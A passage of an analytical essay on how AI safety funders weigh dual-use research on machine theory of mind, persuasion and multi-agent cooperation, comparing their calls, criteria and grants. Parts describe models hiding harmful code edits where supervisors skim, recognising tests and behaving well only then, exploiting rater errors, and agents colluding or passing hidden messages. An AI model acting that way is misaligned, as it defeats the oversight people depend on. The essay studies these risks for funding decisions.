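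A third Foresight project aims only to reduce a model's propensity to deceive. Its researchers think a model will be less likely to deceive if its internal representations are similar when it reasons about itself and about others. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require the model to get better at inferring beliefs. But it could make the model worse at this, since passing the Sally test means keeping Sally's belief about the marble separate from one's own. A useful assistant would need to be honest and still recognize when someone's belief is false.

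### Whether the calls admit social skill, and whether they exclude capability work

The published calls give a better idea of what these funders wanted. The table compares them on two points.

| Call | Where social modelling comes in | Rule against work that mainly raises capability |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety (2025) | As something to test, such as predicting which errors supervisors will notice | No general rule, but one area requires work that companies would not do anyway |
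| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations (2025) | Persuasion, as a threat to human oversight | None found; prefers tests of specific dangerous skills to tests of general ones |
| Schmidt Sciences (2026) | Manipulative behaviour towards users, and coerciveness between agents | None, but excludes general capability tests with no clear link to safety |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | No stated position, though the grants include cognitive science | None among the published assessment criteria |
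| Foresight, multi-agent security and its 2026 call | Preventing manipulation, and building agents that negotiate | None, though Foresight is interested in differential technology development |

#### Open Philanthropy's technical safety call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 research areas. The funder marked eight as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar in three others. The two areas closest to theory of mind were in neither group.

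One concern was models that hide dangerous behaviour until after their developers have released them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call for proposals, includes among its suggested projects a test of whether a model can predict which mistakes in its work human supervisors will detect. For example, a programmer checking a model's code might read the main calculation carefully but skim the file that records errors. A model that predicted this could put a harmful change in that file. Doing so requires predicting what the programmer will miss, much as the Sally–Anne test requires a child to recognise what Sally does not know.

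The same part of the guide mentions tests of whether a model can work out facts about an unnamed author from their writing style. Open Philanthropy was interested in what this skill implies about a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that can tell an evaluator's invented request from a real customer's could behave well only when it is being tested.

The other area was reward hacking of human oversight. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters make mistakes. If raters usually score a confident answer above one that admits a doubt, training rewards the model for hiding uncertainty, whether or not it explicitly represents what raters believe. Open Philanthropy asked for research in which the mistakes came from humans, and preferred projects that studied whether models learned to exploit those mistakes.

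In both areas, the concern is that a model might use its knowledge of people against its supervisors. Open Philanthropy was less interested in companies that deliberately use such knowledge against their customers. In its favourite area on misbehaviour, it looked mainly for actions that a model's developers had explicitly tried to forbid, and it cared more about unintended harm. The silent taxi assistant would therefore have been a poor fit, as it was for NSF's safety program.

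Open Philanthropy did not exclude research that raises capability. It also favoured practical uses of techniques that examine a model's internal workings. One suggested use was getting the best possible performance out of a model during tests, and the guide notes that a strong version of this could raise the model's capabilities after training.

Open Philanthropy considered what companies would do without its money. Proposals for models that do more of their reasoning in readable text had to go further "than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". It also preferred research on competent misbehaviour to research on blunders, because it expected blunders to become rarer as models became more capable. By that reasoning, a project on an assistant that reads its users well and exploits them would have been a better candidate for funding than a project to stop an assistant misreading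 them.

#### Open Philanthropy's capability evaluations call

In a separate 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better tests of what AI systems can do. Its list of dangerous capabilities worth testing includes those "directly relevant to undermining human oversight, such as scheming, situational awareness, or persuasion". Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

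A test of theory of mind would have had difficulty meeting Open Philanthropy's criteria. The funder preferred tests of specific dangerous skills to tests of the general skills that lead to them, such as a test of hacking over a test of programming. Theory of mind is to manipulation roughly what programming is to hacking. A proposed test also had to involve agents that pursue goals over several steps, and be hard enough that a high score would be strong evidence of a serious risk. Passing the Sally-Anne test is not such evidence, since a harmless assistant would pass too.

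Theory of mind might have fitted better in another part of the call, on the science of testing. There, Open Philanthropy asked whether researchers could break a dangerous skill into components and track each one. A team could have measured how much of a model's persuasive power came from inferring people's beliefs, and whether gains in inference came before gains in persuasion. If they did, researchers could have used a cheap test of inference to tell when an expensive persuasion experiment was due.

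#### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of up to $5 million or more. In its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the organization asks when models reinforce "manipulative, misleading, or approval-seeking dynamics" over long conversations with real users, and how to measure properties that arise when agents interact, including coerciveness and strategic competence.

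Two of its questions concern the balance between helpful and harmful effects. The first is whether richer internal models of the world make an AI system more robust or mainly help it find ways around its constraints. This question also applies to theory of mind, because any rich model of the world includes a model of other people's minds. The second is whether some interventions "differentially preserve human agency", which researchers might measure by how much better a person does with the AI system's help. A tutor that identifies the step a pupil has misunderstood and explains it should score higher on this measure than one that only supplies the answer.

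Schmidt Sciences required proposals to advance the science of trustworthy AI and give a plausible argument that success would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced systems. Applicants did not have to show that this benefit would exceed any increase in capability. The list of excluded topics includes near-term product engineering and policy research, but not capability-raising work in general. Proposals were due in May 2026, with decisions promised for the summer.

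Schmidt Sciences is also a partner in a 2026 joint call described in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

#### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which combines public money with contributions from other funders. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries entered its first round. Staff judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessments. Sixty won grants, according to UK AISI.

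Fewer than one in thirteen applicants succeeded, so the institute had plenty of room to favour some kinds of project over others, unlike the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024. Its five criteria don't include whether a project would help harmful uses, although a reviewer could raise this under relevance. The institute supported cognitive science, which could include research into how people misjudge the AI systems they supervise. Such research would involve people's theory of mind, but the field's name alone doesn't show that the institute chose to fund social modelling.

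#### Foresight

The Foresight Institute has the most explicit interest in the balance between good and bad uses. It says it is especially interested in proposals that map opportunities, particularly for differential technology development. Its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security asks for methods that demonstrably prevent collusion and manipulation, and for agents that negotiate "Pareto-preferred" deals, which leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Foresight also prioritizes systems that protect vulnerable participants and correct imbalances of power. This fills a gap in the argument by Dafoe and colleagues that gains in coercive skill cancel out, since the gains cancel out only if both sides have the skill.

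Even so, a past grant listed on the same page paid for socially complex game environments intended to support "both safety and capabilities research" on cooperation and conflict, so Foresight evidently did not consider a capability benefit disqualifying.

### The argument about capability side effects

A well-known argument for refusing to fund theory-of-mind research is that much research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more capable in general, which brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time to make them safe. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika gave the best-known statement of this argument in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where they argued that safety researchers should try to improve the balance between safety and capability with as few side effects on general capability as possible.

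A real improvement can produce little or no net safety, as an invented example shows. An assistant misreads one request in ten, so a user who makes 100 requests a month gets 10 mistakes. Researchers improve its understanding of what people mean, and the error rate falls to one in twenty. Because the assistant is now more useful, the average user makes 300 requests a month and gets 15 mistakes, half again as many as before, even though each request is safer.

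Most users would still prefer the new assistant, which gets 285 requests right instead of 90. The argument is much stronger when a single mistake could be disastrous, because no number of successful requests would make up for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika were concerned with risks of that kind, including human extinction.

They also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to assess their own work. Its questions include how the work improves safety more than general capability, whether it advances tasks that ordinary capability research already pursues, whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts the skill involved, and whether the safety gain results only from a gain in capability.

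A project to train a language model to track people's beliefs would do badly on most of these questions. Companies already want assistants that understand their users, and any gain in safety would come from better understanding. The answer to the question about cognitive ability is less clear, because the link between theory of mind and general intelligence in people seems to be only moderate. A project to test whether a finished model exploits lonely users would do much better, since it needn't make the model more capable.

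*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others, tested the concern by combining models' results on standard capability tests into one score and checking how closely results on supposed safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, so a lab could report progress on safety that came entirely from building a larger model. A funder could run the same check on a theory-of-mind test before paying anyone to improve the scores. If the scores mostly rose with general capability, a grant to raise them would pay for something companies were already producing.

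NSF's safety program, which Open Philanthropy partly funded, had refused to pay for gains of that kind, but Open Philanthropy included no equally general rule in its own 2025 calls for proposals.

There is a reasonable case for leaving it out. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product, and a method has to be adopted to protect anyone. A strict rule would also exclude research whose side effects are tiny compared with what companies do anyway. In the example above, the researchers' small contribution to the assistant's usefulness might matter much less than the next model release, while their method for reducing errors might still work on the new model. Whether this is so depends on how neglected the capability work is, which can't be judged from the size of the side effect alone.

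Like NSF's rule, an exclusion for capability work does not separate helpful uses from harmful ones. A small program that listens to phone calls and picks out people too polite to hang up would add almost nothing to general AI capability, so it could pass a test for capability side effects, but its most obvious users are fraudsters. A general improvement in AI's understanding of people's intentions might help cooperation more than exploitation and still fail that test. A funder concerned about both capability side effects and harmful uses would need to assess each separately.

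### Critch's ranking

In November 2020, a month before Dafoe and colleagues proposed the field of cooperative AI, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published the post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much it would help prevent AI from causing human extinction, with separate scores for its educational value and neglectedness. Several of the areas involve social skill.

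| Research area | Connection with social skill | Critch's mark for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Inferring what a person wants | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training agents alongside other agents | 2 |
| Human–robot interaction | Working safely and understandably with people | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Combining many people's wishes into one decision | 7 |
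| Accountability in machine learning | Letting outsiders hold AI developers responsible | 8 |

Critch gave the lowest marks to the two areas that contribute most directly to machine social intelligence, and high marks to those concerned with groups and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues made similar choices when they listed skills that might favour cooperation over coercion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Critch was asking about extinction, while Dafoe and colleagues were asking about coercion.

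Critch also predicted that by 2030 preference learning and multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all. He has been right about preference learning so far. Developers used it to train ChatGPT, released in 2022, by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they preferred.

Critch's marks are his own judgements, and nobody else could reproduce them from a stated procedure. They also describe whole areas, whereas funders choose projects. Ariel Procaccia's Cooperative AI Foundation grant, for learning each person's preferences from their behaviour and then combining them fairly, belongs partly to an area marked 1 and partly to one marked 7. Averaging these to 4 would not tell a reviewer which part of the project was new. The ranking is most useful as a warning that work on understanding people may be both unhelpful to safety and well funded by others.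 A funder can then check whether this is true of a particular proposal.

### Paying for measurement and defence

If companies will improve machines' social skill whatever philanthropies do, the obvious course for a philanthropy is to fund what companies have less reason to provide. A company gains much more from an assistant that understands its customers than from an independent test of whether the assistant exploits them, or a tool that warns them when it does. This approach fits the broader plan in Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which prioritizes public visibility into AI capabilities and risks, technical and policy safeguards, and the people and institutions needed for both.

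The assumption that the skill is coming anyway is only partly right for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Rand, 2025) reports an experiment on 707 political issues that checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by language models. Additional training after a model's main training made it up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Increasing a model's size or tailoring its messages to the individual seemed to matter less. Companies may therefore make their models larger without making them much more persuasive, while a campaign could use training or instructions to make a modest model much more persuasive.

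The same research makes it harder to learn about theory of mind from Open Philanthropy's persuasion grants. Understanding a person's beliefs ought to help most with tailoring a message to them, but the larger gains came from finding and using information quickly. A persuasion test might therefore give a low score to a model with excellent theory of mind but few facts, or a high score to one that bombards everybody with the same claims. Bergen's negotiation games may be better tests of social skill, because a player with a hidden goal has to work out what the other side wants.

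Rand also reports that where the methods increased persuasion, they systematically reduced accuracy. A funder that measured only how much people's opinions changed would have recorded progress while accuracy fell. Measuring accuracy in the same conversations costs little more and shows whether gains in persuasion come with losses in accuracy.

Measuring the worst case poses a harder problem. Open Philanthropy wanted evaluators to establish reliable upper limits on what a model could do, including after further training. For persuasion, that would mean training a model to be as persuasive as possible and then testing it. Evaluators would have to create the capability they were worried about, and they would have reason to keep their method secret.

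Published tests of persuasion, like tests of deception, can become training targets. A developer can have a model attempt a test thousands of times and reward the attempts that score well.

Withholding some of the questions solves only part of this problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on the public half of a manipulation test until it scores 80 on that half. If the model scores 55 on the private half, it has learned the particular questions, and the public score is misleading. If it scores 80 on both halves, the test is still accurate, but the developer now has a more manipulative model. Open Philanthropy required representative private test sets. Its call also invited guidance on how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", a problem for which it had no ready answer.

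The risk of publishing a test depends on what the test rewards. For example, a test might score how often an assistant corrects a user's mistake when it would profit from staying silent. Training on that test would push the assistant towards honesty. At worst, the assistant would learn to recognise the test and behave well only then, making the score uninformative. Tests of what a model tends to do are therefore safer to publish than tests of what it can do, though they are easier to fool. Schmidt Sciences asked for research on this weakness, including how to keep measurements informative when models behave differently under evaluation. It also listed the lack of a credible argument for a test's validity, including under pressure to score well, among the common reasons for rejecting proposals.

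Foresight Institute acknowledges in its latest call, the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, that "systems that make cooperation easier can also make collusion and manipulation easier". It says the best proposals will show how cooperation and safeguards can reinforce each other. The call is open until 31 October 2026. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and recipients must release their code, data and outputs openly. Open release lets more people use and check a tool that detects manipulation, but it also lets a manipulator test messages against the tool and keep only those that escape detection. Foresight's other multi-agent call only gave priority to open and transparent ways for agents to interact, and its general terms allowed confidentiality where a project required it.

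## The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 criteria and the 2026 joint call

After about 350 proposals led to three awards in one year, the Cooperative AI Foundation rewrote its call for research. It listed specific research areas, explained how reviewers would judge proposals, and raised the problem of dual-use skills in several places. In June 2026 it joined other organisations to set up a fund of up to $10 million. The fund's published considerations for choosing projects do not mention harm.

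*Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) also announced a new application procedure. Applicants would first submit an outline of at most two pages, and only those with the best outlines would write a full proposal, which they could revise in response to reviewers' comments before the final decision. The foundation expected this to cut its effort in the early stages by about 40%. It accepted that it would wrongly reject a few proposals, but thought it unlikely to lose an exceptional one because those are easy to recognise. A project whose main strength is a careful plan for handling a dangerous skill may be harder to recognise from a two-page outline.

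### Five criteria

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* sets out the questions for every proposal:

1. Impact: how important would the results be for society, and could this be among the most important work in the field now?
2. Tractability: can anyone solve the problem, and can this team?
3. Neglectedness: how likely is very similar work to happen soon without the grant?
4. Risk: could the project have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and are the applicants managing them?
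5. Cost-effectiveness: does the budget suit the work, with overheads as low as possible?

The question about risk screens proposals for harm. In the EU's awareness program, ethics experts examined harm separately from the scientists who scored the proposals. The foundation considered harm and scientific merit in the same assessment, so a reviewer's doubts about misuse could in principle lower a proposal's ranking. But the foundation published no weights, so an outsider can't tell how much promise would outweigh a serious risk.

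### What the foundation marked down

The Cooperative AI Foundation explained in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that it believes the most important failures of cooperation happen when agents have different objectives. Work in which all agents share the same objectives was therefore much less likely to score well on impact. DARPA's rescue games, where nobody gained by misleading a teammate, would have been at a disadvantage.

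The foundation was stricter in one research area, on giving AI agents reasons to cooperate. It did not expect to fund any work there that relies on agents sharing rewards or on someone controlling every agent's design. This makes sense if competing companies will each release their own agents, because nobody will be able to make those agents share a goal. Experiments with conflicting interests also let researchers observe exploitation, but they give the agents a reason to learn to exploit others.

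The call excluded research on aligning one AI system with one person, although the foundation acknowledged that a person and a machine are technically two agents. It wanted problems involving several artificial agents, or several people and at least one artificial agent. Other funders already spend far more on aligning single systems. Eligibility depends partly on how applicants describe a project. A study of whether a taxi assistant is honest with its user would probably be ineligible, but a study of an assistant that serves both a traveller and a restaurant paying commission might qualify, because two parties with different interests rely on the same machine.

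The foundation marked down commercially valuable research because such work can usually attract other money. Commercial value is easier to judge than what would have happened without a grant. The rule counts heavily against projects that only make machines better at understanding people, which companies want for their own products. It can also penalise protective work. A tool that warns shoppers when a sales agent is exploiting them might sell well, and would lose marks for neglectedness even if it did a lot of good.

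The foundation also preferred work that could matter to very large populations, such as AI tools for collective decisions or ways to avoid severe conflicts involving AI systems. Dafoe and colleagues had used self-driving cars to illustrate cooperative skills in 2020, but by 2025 the foundation was citing coordination between autonomous vehicles as an application too narrow to excite it.

### Capabilities and propensities

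The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the highest priority to evaluating capabilities and propensities. It warned applicants that many capabilities are dual-use and said it was particularly likely to fund definitions or metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses. This is an asymmetry criterion, but it applies to research that measures capabilities and leaves open how the foundation would treat research that builds them.

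These propensities include spite, vengefulness, a liking for influence over others, and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* points out that the same propensity can help or harm depending on the setting. An agent that punishes cheats may preserve a fishing agreement or turn a misunderstanding into a feud.

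The foundation also distinguished cooperativeness from pure altruism. If one of two factories on a river never dumps waste in it, whatever the other does, the other can dump freely. Few owners would want an agent that others could exploit like this, so the foundation asked for propensities that produce mutual benefit even when some agents try to take advantage. Research on propensities appeals to funders worried about misuse because it can change how a system uses its understanding of others without improving that understanding.

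The foundation's website had stated a preference for differential progress since about 2022, yet in its 2025 call it invited research on how far such progress is possible. One way to study this is to train copies of one model in different ways and check whether any method makes them better at finding deals that benefit both sides without making them better at cheating a partner. This would give stronger evidence than comparing the two skills across many existing models. Companies tend to improve all of a model's skills at once, so the two could rise together even if it were possible to improve one alone. The foundation's rules pointed towards training experiments, because for studies of how capabilities arise it expected to fund only work that aimed at general conclusions about causes.

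If the foundation had no way to advance cooperative capabilities ahead of dual-use ones, favoring some social skills over others would achieve little, though it could still support institutions or better propensities.

### A stricter rule for opponent shaping

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* contains the most explicit comparison of good and bad effects. It describes both opponent shaping, in which an agent influences what others learn, and methods by which agents reward and penalise one another as potentially dual-use. The foundation said it would not fund work in this area if it thought the contribution to "downside risks" outweighed the positive impact. This is also an asymmetry criterion, because it compares the two effects, but it sets a minimum and does not rank the projects above it. Even proposal A in the worked example would pass, with 30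 points of cooperative skill against 25 of exploitative skill.

The foundation also hoped these methods would have three properties. If everyone used the method, the outcome should be good for the group, and nobody should gain by abandoning it. The method should still work if some agents do not use it.

The two traders who deal with each other every week show how much difference these conditions can make. A trader who starts out fair and then copies its partner's last move does well with another copier, and both earn 3 points a week. Neither gains by cheating in the long run, and a copier who meets a constant cheat loses only in the first week. Two traders who each cheat every third week and punish cheating with ten weeks of cheating do worse. Both cheat in week three, and their punishments keep setting off new ones, so they earn 1 point a week from then on. The foundation's conditions therefore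 favour the copier over the extortionist, a preference missing from the published description of its £10,000 grant for opponent shaping in 2023.

The condition about agents that don't use the method protects the method's users more clearly than it protects others. An extortionist does very well against an ordinary learner, but the learner is the one who needs protection.

### One proposal under the criteria

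Suppose a university team wants to study theory of mind in bargaining. One agent negotiates for a bakery that owns a delivery van. A florist's agent wants to hire the van but wrongly assumes it is busy in the afternoons. If the bakery's agent notices the mistake and corrects it, the two can agree on an afternoon slot and gain 6 points each. If it notices but says nothing, the florist pays a high price for a morning slot, and the bakery gains 7 points while the florist gains only 1.

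The team could ask for money to train agents to detect such mistakes more accurately. Or it could ask for money to build a test that measures how often an agent finds the better deal when told to benefit both sides, how often it profits from the mistake when told to, and what it does when told only to represent the bakery. The first two are capabilities and the last is a propensity. The table gives the likely verdict on each proposal.

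| Criterion | Training agents to detect mistaken beliefs | Testing helpful and exploitative uses separately |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Mixed-motive, but better detection serves both uses | Fits both high-priority areas and separates the uses |
| Tractability | Good, because the team sets the florist's belief and can check each guess | Good, for the same reason |
| Neglectedness | Poor, since companies want better negotiators | Better, though the foundation had already funded a test of negotiation and deception |
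| Risk | High, with no obvious safeguard | Moderate, since a developer could train on the exploitation score |
| Cost-effectiveness | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget |

The test is the stronger proposal, but it would still need work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* asks applicants to justify building a new benchmark when they could extend an existing one. The team would also have to specify which partners the agent will face, including some that try to exploit it, and explain why AI progress won't soon produce perfect scores. The team could make the florist's mistake harder to detect as models improve, or add a rival bidder.

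The foundation allowed researchers to create uncooperative agents for testing, provided that the bad behaviour could plausibly arise from realistic training. For example, a team might build a florist's agent that lies about its budget. To manage the risk, the team could publish its method and overall scores but keep the exploitation scenarios private. The foundation did not define appropriate risk management, so reviewers would have to decide whether this was enough.

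The foundation capped overheads at 10% of direct costs. A team with direct costs of £136,000 could add up to £13,600 in overheads, for a total of £149,600, which is close to the median of the foundation's earlier grants.

### The grants that began in 2025

By 22 July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published three grants that began that year, worth about £150,000 in total at 13 Swedish kronor to the pound.

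| Recipient | Sum | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala University | 639,830 kronor | Measuring the capabilities that make coercion possible |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How AI agents acquire goals such as spite |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | Risks to international peace from interaction between AI agents |

#### Coercive capabilities

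Hatz set out to develop practical measures of the capabilities behind coercion and to model the risk at different capability levels. The foundation notes in its summary that some of these capabilities, including the ability to make credible commitments, are also essential for cooperation.

The ability to make credible threats is hard to separate from the ability to make credible promises. Suppose an agent demands 30 points and threatens to cause a loss of 100 if it doesn't get them. The target does better by paying if it thinks the agent is more than 30% likely to carry out the threat. If the agent instead offers something worth 100 points for 30 points in advance, the target does better by paying if it thinks delivery is more than 30% likely. Anything that makes the agent's word more believable helps with both, so a test of credibility alone would not distinguish extortion from honest trade.

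A metric could tell them apart by comparing the target's final position with where it would have been if the agent had never appeared. The merchant's customer ends up 70 points better off, and the extortionist's victim 30 points worse off. Checking only whether the agent makes a threat or a promise would not be enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the foundation, notes that ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. Even if the hacker keeps that promise, the victim is worse off than before the attack.

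Hatz co-wrote *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) with members of the foundation's staff. The paper found that language-model agents could sway one another's decisions by persuasion, deception and coercion, with deception having the largest effects and coercion the smallest and least consistent. Its subject is very close to the one the foundation paid her to study, but its acknowledgements do not mention her grant, so it is unclear whether the paper came out of that grant.

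Hatz received the foundation's first award in a track for early-career researchers. The foundation expected most applicants to be within two or three years of a doctorate, but Hatz is an associate professor with 11 years' experience in peace and conflict research, according to Uppsala University's *International AI Governance*. The foundation evidently applied the guideline flexibly. Her background suits the project because scholars of conflict have studied threats between states for decades.

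#### Spite and other goals about others

Taylor's project concerns goals that take other agents' preferences into account, including spite, which can block cooperation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a spiteful agent values a deal at its own gain minus half its partner's. A deal that gives the agent 2 points and its partner 5 is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 to the agent, so it refuses, although both would have gained. The agent might refuse even if it understood its partner perfectly, and better theory of mind would only help it find the offers that hurt its partner most.

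Developers typically train a language model on a large body of text and then use reinforcement learning on particular tasks. Taylor planned to investigate whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training text contains more behaviour consistent with that goal. For example, a bargaining exercise might reward the model for finishing ahead of a rival. The model can get this reward by learning to earn more for itself or to leave the rival with less. If its training text is full of characters who enjoy ruining their enemies, it may be more inclined to learn the second. Developers who knew this could change the text or the exercise.

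The foundation listed no results for Taylor's or Hatz's grant in July 2025, when both projects had only recently begun. Neither project aims to make machines better at reading others, which three of the earlier grants aimed to do fairly directly. This difference is consistent with the new priorities, but two projects are little evidence of a pattern.

#### Connections and missing awards

Both researchers have indirect ties to the foundation. Dafoe, one of its trustees, advises the working group that Hatz leads at Uppsala. Taylor's grant went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which helped set up the foundation. Jesse Clifton, who used to work at the Center, became a trustee in June 2025, but the foundation had expected to make its decisions by May. The call allowed advisers, affiliates and contractors to apply and said that external reviewers would play an important role in assessing them.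 It did not mention applicants connected to trustees, but the separate policy on trustees' conflicts of interest presumably covers them.

The foundation said in July 2025 that it had made four more grants that year but had not yet published them. No announcement found by November 2026 identifies the recipients, though the foundation's updated grant list, dated 20 April 2026, may do so. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, Xiao Zhang, David Guzman Piedrahita and Zhijing Jin thank the foundation for partial support. None of them appears among its published research grants, so the money could have come from one of the four grants, a later grant or another of the foundation's programs.

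### The joint call of June 2026

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the new fund would spend up to $10 million on research into the risks of large populations of AI agents with different owners. ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the fund, and Schmidt Sciences ran the application process.

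Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, each lasting one or two years. The total budget would cover ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. Companies could take part in a project but not lead one.

The research agenda has four parts:

- Realistic test environments, such as simulated markets, in which many agents interact over long periods.
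- The science of agent networks, including how the skills, propensities and vulnerability to manipulation of individual agents affect the whole population.
- Stress tests and improvements of the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments.
- Oversight, including ways to detect collusion and hidden messages between agents and to trace a failure to its source.

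Theory of mind does not appear by name. The bakery test would have had trouble getting funded, because it involves only two agents and the funders wanted research on effects across whole populations. A better version would put hundreds of businesses' agents in a rental market and measure how total welfare changes as more of the agents exploit their partners' mistakes.

Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier grants would also have had difficulty qualifying. The foundation and its partners excluded work on AI that mainly helps people cooperate with one another, such as the project on humanitarian negotiators. They also excluded simple game-theory settings, such as the public-good games in the Bonn project, unless researchers had a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents.

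#### From five criteria to eight considerations

The funders of the 2026 joint call said they would judge proposals as a whole. Seven of the considerations they listed roughly match the foundation's 2025 criteria or the scope of its own call.

| 2025 criterion | Closest published consideration in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Impact | Potential impact; fit with the research agenda |
| Tractability | Feasibility; scientific quality; team expertise |
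| Neglectedness | "Philanthropic fit" |
| Risk | None |
| Cost-effectiveness | Appropriate costs |

"Philanthropic fit" is a more specific version of neglectedness. Reviewers had to ask whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives explains why companies are unlikely to solve the problem, rather than estimate whether similar work would happen anyway. For example, a company selling a negotiating agent has little reason to pay for a test showing that the agent cheats its partners. The question matters more when a company is among the funders. Google DeepMind builds AI agents, and Dafoe and Graepel, two of the foundation's five trustees, work there. Google DeepMind's staff know what real systems can do, but they may find some research questions more convenient than others.

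The remaining consideration allows for requirements specific to each funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation said that whoever pays for a selected project may add limits or guidance to the award. For example, a funder could require a team to keep some results private. Like the conditions that the EU's ethics experts could set, these limits can make a risky project safer but don't change the ranking, because they apply only to projects that have already been selected.

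### Whether the concern moved or disappeared

Perhaps the funders no longer needed a question about harm because they had built the concern into the agenda, much of which is about manipulation, collusion and agents that resist being shut down. The funders also excluded work aimed mainly at increasing the capabilities of AI agents, "including their general cooperative capabilities", without a clear safety motivation, and said that adding a safety analysis afterwards would not make such a project eligible. This exclusion goes further than the 2025 call and resembles NSF's refusal to pay for ordinary performance gains. It would probably rule out a project to train agents to guess each other's intentions more accurately.

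Some details also reflect differential progress. The funders were especially interested in commitments that bind each party only if the others are bound too, much like the joint commitments that Dafoe and colleagues had suggested, and in other approaches that reduce downside risks. Test environments had to let researchers study dangerous collective behaviour without any risk that it would escape. In November 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation still stated its interest in differential progress on its website.

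The other reading is that the funders dropped the concern, and the missing question is the best evidence for it. The rule against capability work, like NSF's, does not separate helpful uses from harmful ones. Two proposals can fit the agenda equally well but carry very different risks. One team might build a detector for price-fixing among shopping agents, while another might develop agents that fix prices without being noticed, to find out where detectors fail. The second project could be valuable, but it would produce agents skilled at collusion. Reviewers in 2025 had to ask whether the team was managing that danger, but nothing on the published list in 2026 prompted them to do so. The rule about safe test environments covers accidents during the research better than misuse of its results.

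The funders also excluded unequal access to capable agents from the call, describing it as a separate agenda. Yet Dafoe and colleagues' argument that gains in coercive skill cancel out depends on equal access. A study of what happens when one side's agents understand the other side's much better than the reverse would fit the call if it treated this imbalance as a cause of failure across the network, but not if it aimed to reduce the inequality.

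The first reading explains more of the evidence. Funders who had lost interest in harm would probably not have excluded general cooperative skill by name or asked for commitments with fewer downsides. But projects on a safer subject still need to be checked individually, and in the published record the funders kept the safer subjects and dropped the project checks. Reviewers may still have raised misuse as part of a project's potential impact, or the funders may have asked about it privately.

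The awards would give better evidence. The partners had promised decisions in autumn 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation had announced none on its blog by 26 October. On 24 November its website still listed the fund among closed applications and named no winners. Even a full list of projects may not settle the matter, because any limits on a risky project would be in the award documents, which the funders have not promised to publish.
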